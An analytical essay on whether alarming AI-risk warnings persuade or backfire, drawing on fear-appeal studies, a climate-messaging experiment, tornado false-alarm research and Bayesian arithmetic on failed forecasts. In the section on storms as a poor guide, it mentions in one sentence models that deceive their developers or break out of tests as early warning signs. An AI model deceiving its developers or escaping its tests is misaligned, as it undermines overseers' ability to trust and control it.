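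Messages worked about twice as well when they told people they could do something about the danger and that it would help (an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 without such a statement). This fits the Oxford result, in which confidence in regulation seemed to matter more than fear. Many alarm texts are weak on this point because a reader cannot personally slow down an AI laboratory, whereas someone warned about a disease can get vaccinated the next day.

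In the 21 samples where researchers had compared at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages were about as persuasive as moderately frightening ones. They did 0.05 standard deviations worse, but the estimate is imprecise, and effects from −0.34 to 0.24 were consistent with the data. If the result applies to AI, an author who exaggerates gains no extra support but doesn't drive readers away either.

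Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired. They also found that mentioning death did not weaken a message, contrary to the theory that Trippenbach and colleagues used to explain why people resist talk of extinction. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, however, describes a long dispute in which critics argue that fear provokes defensive reactions and rarely works. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. But only one study had checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference.

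### Pressure on people who disagree

Psychologists have long suspected that frightened people may become hostile to whoever frightened them. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach listed aggression towards the communicator, inattention and avoiding the subject as the main reactions to an alarming message, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*.

The largest relevant test concerns climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One exercise, which used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of warming, increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other. But it reduced support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate (up to about 65 on a scale of 100).

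An appeal to join others in a common effort also backfired, cutting willingness to share information by up to 12% among people who believed least in climate change. Resentment at social pressure is a plausible explanation, but Vlasceanu and colleagues did not measure it. People may instead have disliked being counted as part of a movement they rejected.

People who read the doom messages also did less of a tedious number task. Participants could complete up to eight pages, and the researchers had a tree planted for each one. This is weak evidence that fear makes people give up, because the exercises that lowered effort also took the longest, and participants may have run out of time or patience. A later study, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025), found some evidence that similar messages increase effort.

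The climate study is the best available evidence on partisan sorting, but it is indirect because it grouped people by their beliefs rather than by party. A frightening message may make believers more vocal and doubters more hostile. Average opinion could then stay the same while the two sides move apart, making it harder to pass a bill that needs votes from both. The sides were less fixed on AI than on climate policy, at least until 2026, so the same message probably had fewer committed opponents to provoke.

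### Sirens and road salt

Unlike this research, studies of weather forecasting follow people after a prediction has failed. According to Barnes, 75% of the tornado warnings that America's National Weather Service issued in 2008 were false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used casualties from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in regions with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. After controlling for other differences, such as the strength of the storm, they found that a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

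This result is the most worrying for people who write AI warnings, because it is based on deaths rather than opinions. But regions with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure. Their method also can't distinguish lost trust from habituation, since both would lead fewer people to take shelter from a tornado.

People who often hear sirens may stop noticing them or stop trusting them. A nurse in Joplin, Missouri, where a tornado killed more than 150 people in May 2011, told Davies (2011, *Do we warn too much*) that staff heard sirens so often they had become "tone deaf" to them. In Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren kept going off by mistake, a resident still felt a rush of panic but told Nautilus (*Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*) that she would now wait and check, adding "I just don't trust it anymore".

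False alarms have a smaller effect in the laboratory. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salting when no freeze followed. Participants who got the least reliable advice followed it less and made worse decisions, but InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reported that the effect was moderate. Small changes in the false-alarm rate made no significant difference.

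Giving people the probability of a freeze helped more. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions. One reason, which LeClerc and Joslyn had suggested in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (2011), may be that a forecast seems more accurate if the weather falls within the range it gave. For example, someone who hears "30% chance of ice" has no reason to feel misled if the road is dry.

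Of the five mechanisms, alarm fatigue through habituation to frightening messages has the least experimental support. Tannenbaum and colleagues include one study from 1977 that varied the number of exposures. After a single exposure, the highly frightening version did better than the moderate one by 0.58 standard deviations, but after several exposures it did worse by 0.43. Habituation would produce this pattern, but the groups had only 17 to 25 people each, so either result could be chance.

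### How much should a missed forecast cost?

Probability theory shows how much a failed prediction should reduce trust in a forecaster. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be right, and the sceptic gives some disaster a 1% chance of happening by a certain date. The date passes and the disaster doesn't happen.

The sceptic had given a 99% chance of no disaster. A forecaster who put the chance of disaster at 20% had given an 80% chance of no disaster. Belief in the forecaster should now be the forecaster's probability divided by the sum of the two, which is 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.99), or about 45%. If the forecaster had instead put the chance of disaster at 90%, belief should be 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%. The same rule gives the increase in belief in the forecaster if the disaster does happen.

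| Forecast | Belief in the forecaster if nothing happens | If the disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 95% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% |

Someone who says 90% instead of 20% gains four points of belief after a correct warning and loses 36 after a false one. A forecaster could make about ten 20% forecasts, be wrong every time and still have slightly more credibility than after one wrong forecast at 90%. This assumes the forecasts are independent, whereas ten warnings about the same event, each with a new deadline, are closer to one forecast whose deadline is repeatedly revised.

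Audiences often treat the two forecasters alike, partly because they never see the probability or forget it. When a headline reports that an expert fears disaster, readers remember the disaster but not how likely the expert thought it was. Many alarm texts give no number at all, leaving readers to supply their own from words such as "could" and "likely". Matt Shumer mentioned a 20% chance only after his essay on jobs had spread, and readers of "AI 2027" remembered its title better than its range of dates. People also tend to sort predictions into right and wrong, so a 20% forecast looks wrong to them whenever the event doesn't happen, even though the forecast implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

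Opponents have a reason to encourage readers to treat everyone who warns about AI as a single forecaster, as David Sacks did when he declared in 2025 that the "doomer" forecasts had been refuted. If readers do this, a person who gave a careful estimate of 20% shares the blame for somebody else's 90%. The overconfident author then takes only part of the blame for a mistake, which makes overconfidence more tempting.

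### Where storms are a poor guide

Forecasters issue thousands of storm warnings, so researchers can calculate a false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that proved wrong. Nobody can do this for warnings of an AI catastrophe, because it might happen once or never and there may be no smaller version of it to learn from.

The problem is worse for predictions of extinction, because no reader will ever see one come true. However great the danger was, the public record can contain only predictions that failed and predictions whose deadlines haven't arrived. Treating that record as evidence of safety would be a mistake, but the same reasoning would protect anyone who predicts doom from criticism. It is fairer to judge forecasters by their other predictions. Someone who predicts that AI will escape human control normally also predicts earlier signs, such as models that deceive their developers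 or break out of tests, and readers can check whether those appear.

A successful AI warning can also look exactly like a false alarm, because it can prevent the harm it predicted. A tornado takes the same path whether or not anyone sounds a siren, but a company warned about its model may restrict it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Slowing AI development is also a much bigger step than going down to a cellar, which takes a family a few minutes. It could delay medical progress by years and cost a great deal of money, so people would be right to demand better evidence for it.

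### Are strong warnings worth the risk?

The argument for strong warnings begins with the size of the possible loss. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering. Its principle is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Any good warning system for rare disasters must therefore produce many false alarms. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a disaster that costs $100 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A government that acts when the chance is 2% will be right to take such precautions, even though 49 out of 50 will turn out to have been unnecessary.

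The experiments support this side. Fear usually persuades people a little, extinction headlines don't make readers care less about present harms, and a moderate number of false alarms does limited damage. A warning may also need to succeed only once if it helps create a lasting body such as Britain's AI institute.

The argument against exaggerating risks is that lost trust is hardest to rebuild when people need it most. If warnings in 2023 and 2026 lead officials to ignore a correct one in 2028, the people who wrote the earlier warnings will have helped cause the disaster they feared. Only a small number of officials and legislators decide policy, and some keep track of who has been wrong. A senior Democrat said in September 2026 that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, and the climate study suggests that frightening messages can strengthen the doubts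 of people whose votes a bill needs. Readers also base decisions about their savings and careers on these texts, and an author who exaggerates a risk keeps them from weighing it for themselves.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different things. The calculation about precautions supports strong warnings but not overstated ones, because it works only with an honest probability. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone can say so, and that is already very alarming. Overstating the risk would be justified only if people ignored the honest figure and acted on an inflated one. The research on fear gives little reason to expect that, since the most frightening messages persuade no better than moderate ones.

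A text can be frightening without claiming more than its author knows, and the 2023 extinction statement reached a prime minister that way. This weakens one possible defense of overstatement, which is that getting read is harder than persuading readers, because a calm essay may reach nobody in public, whereas everyone in an experiment reads the message. The 12.1% rise in sharing after doom messages does support that defense.
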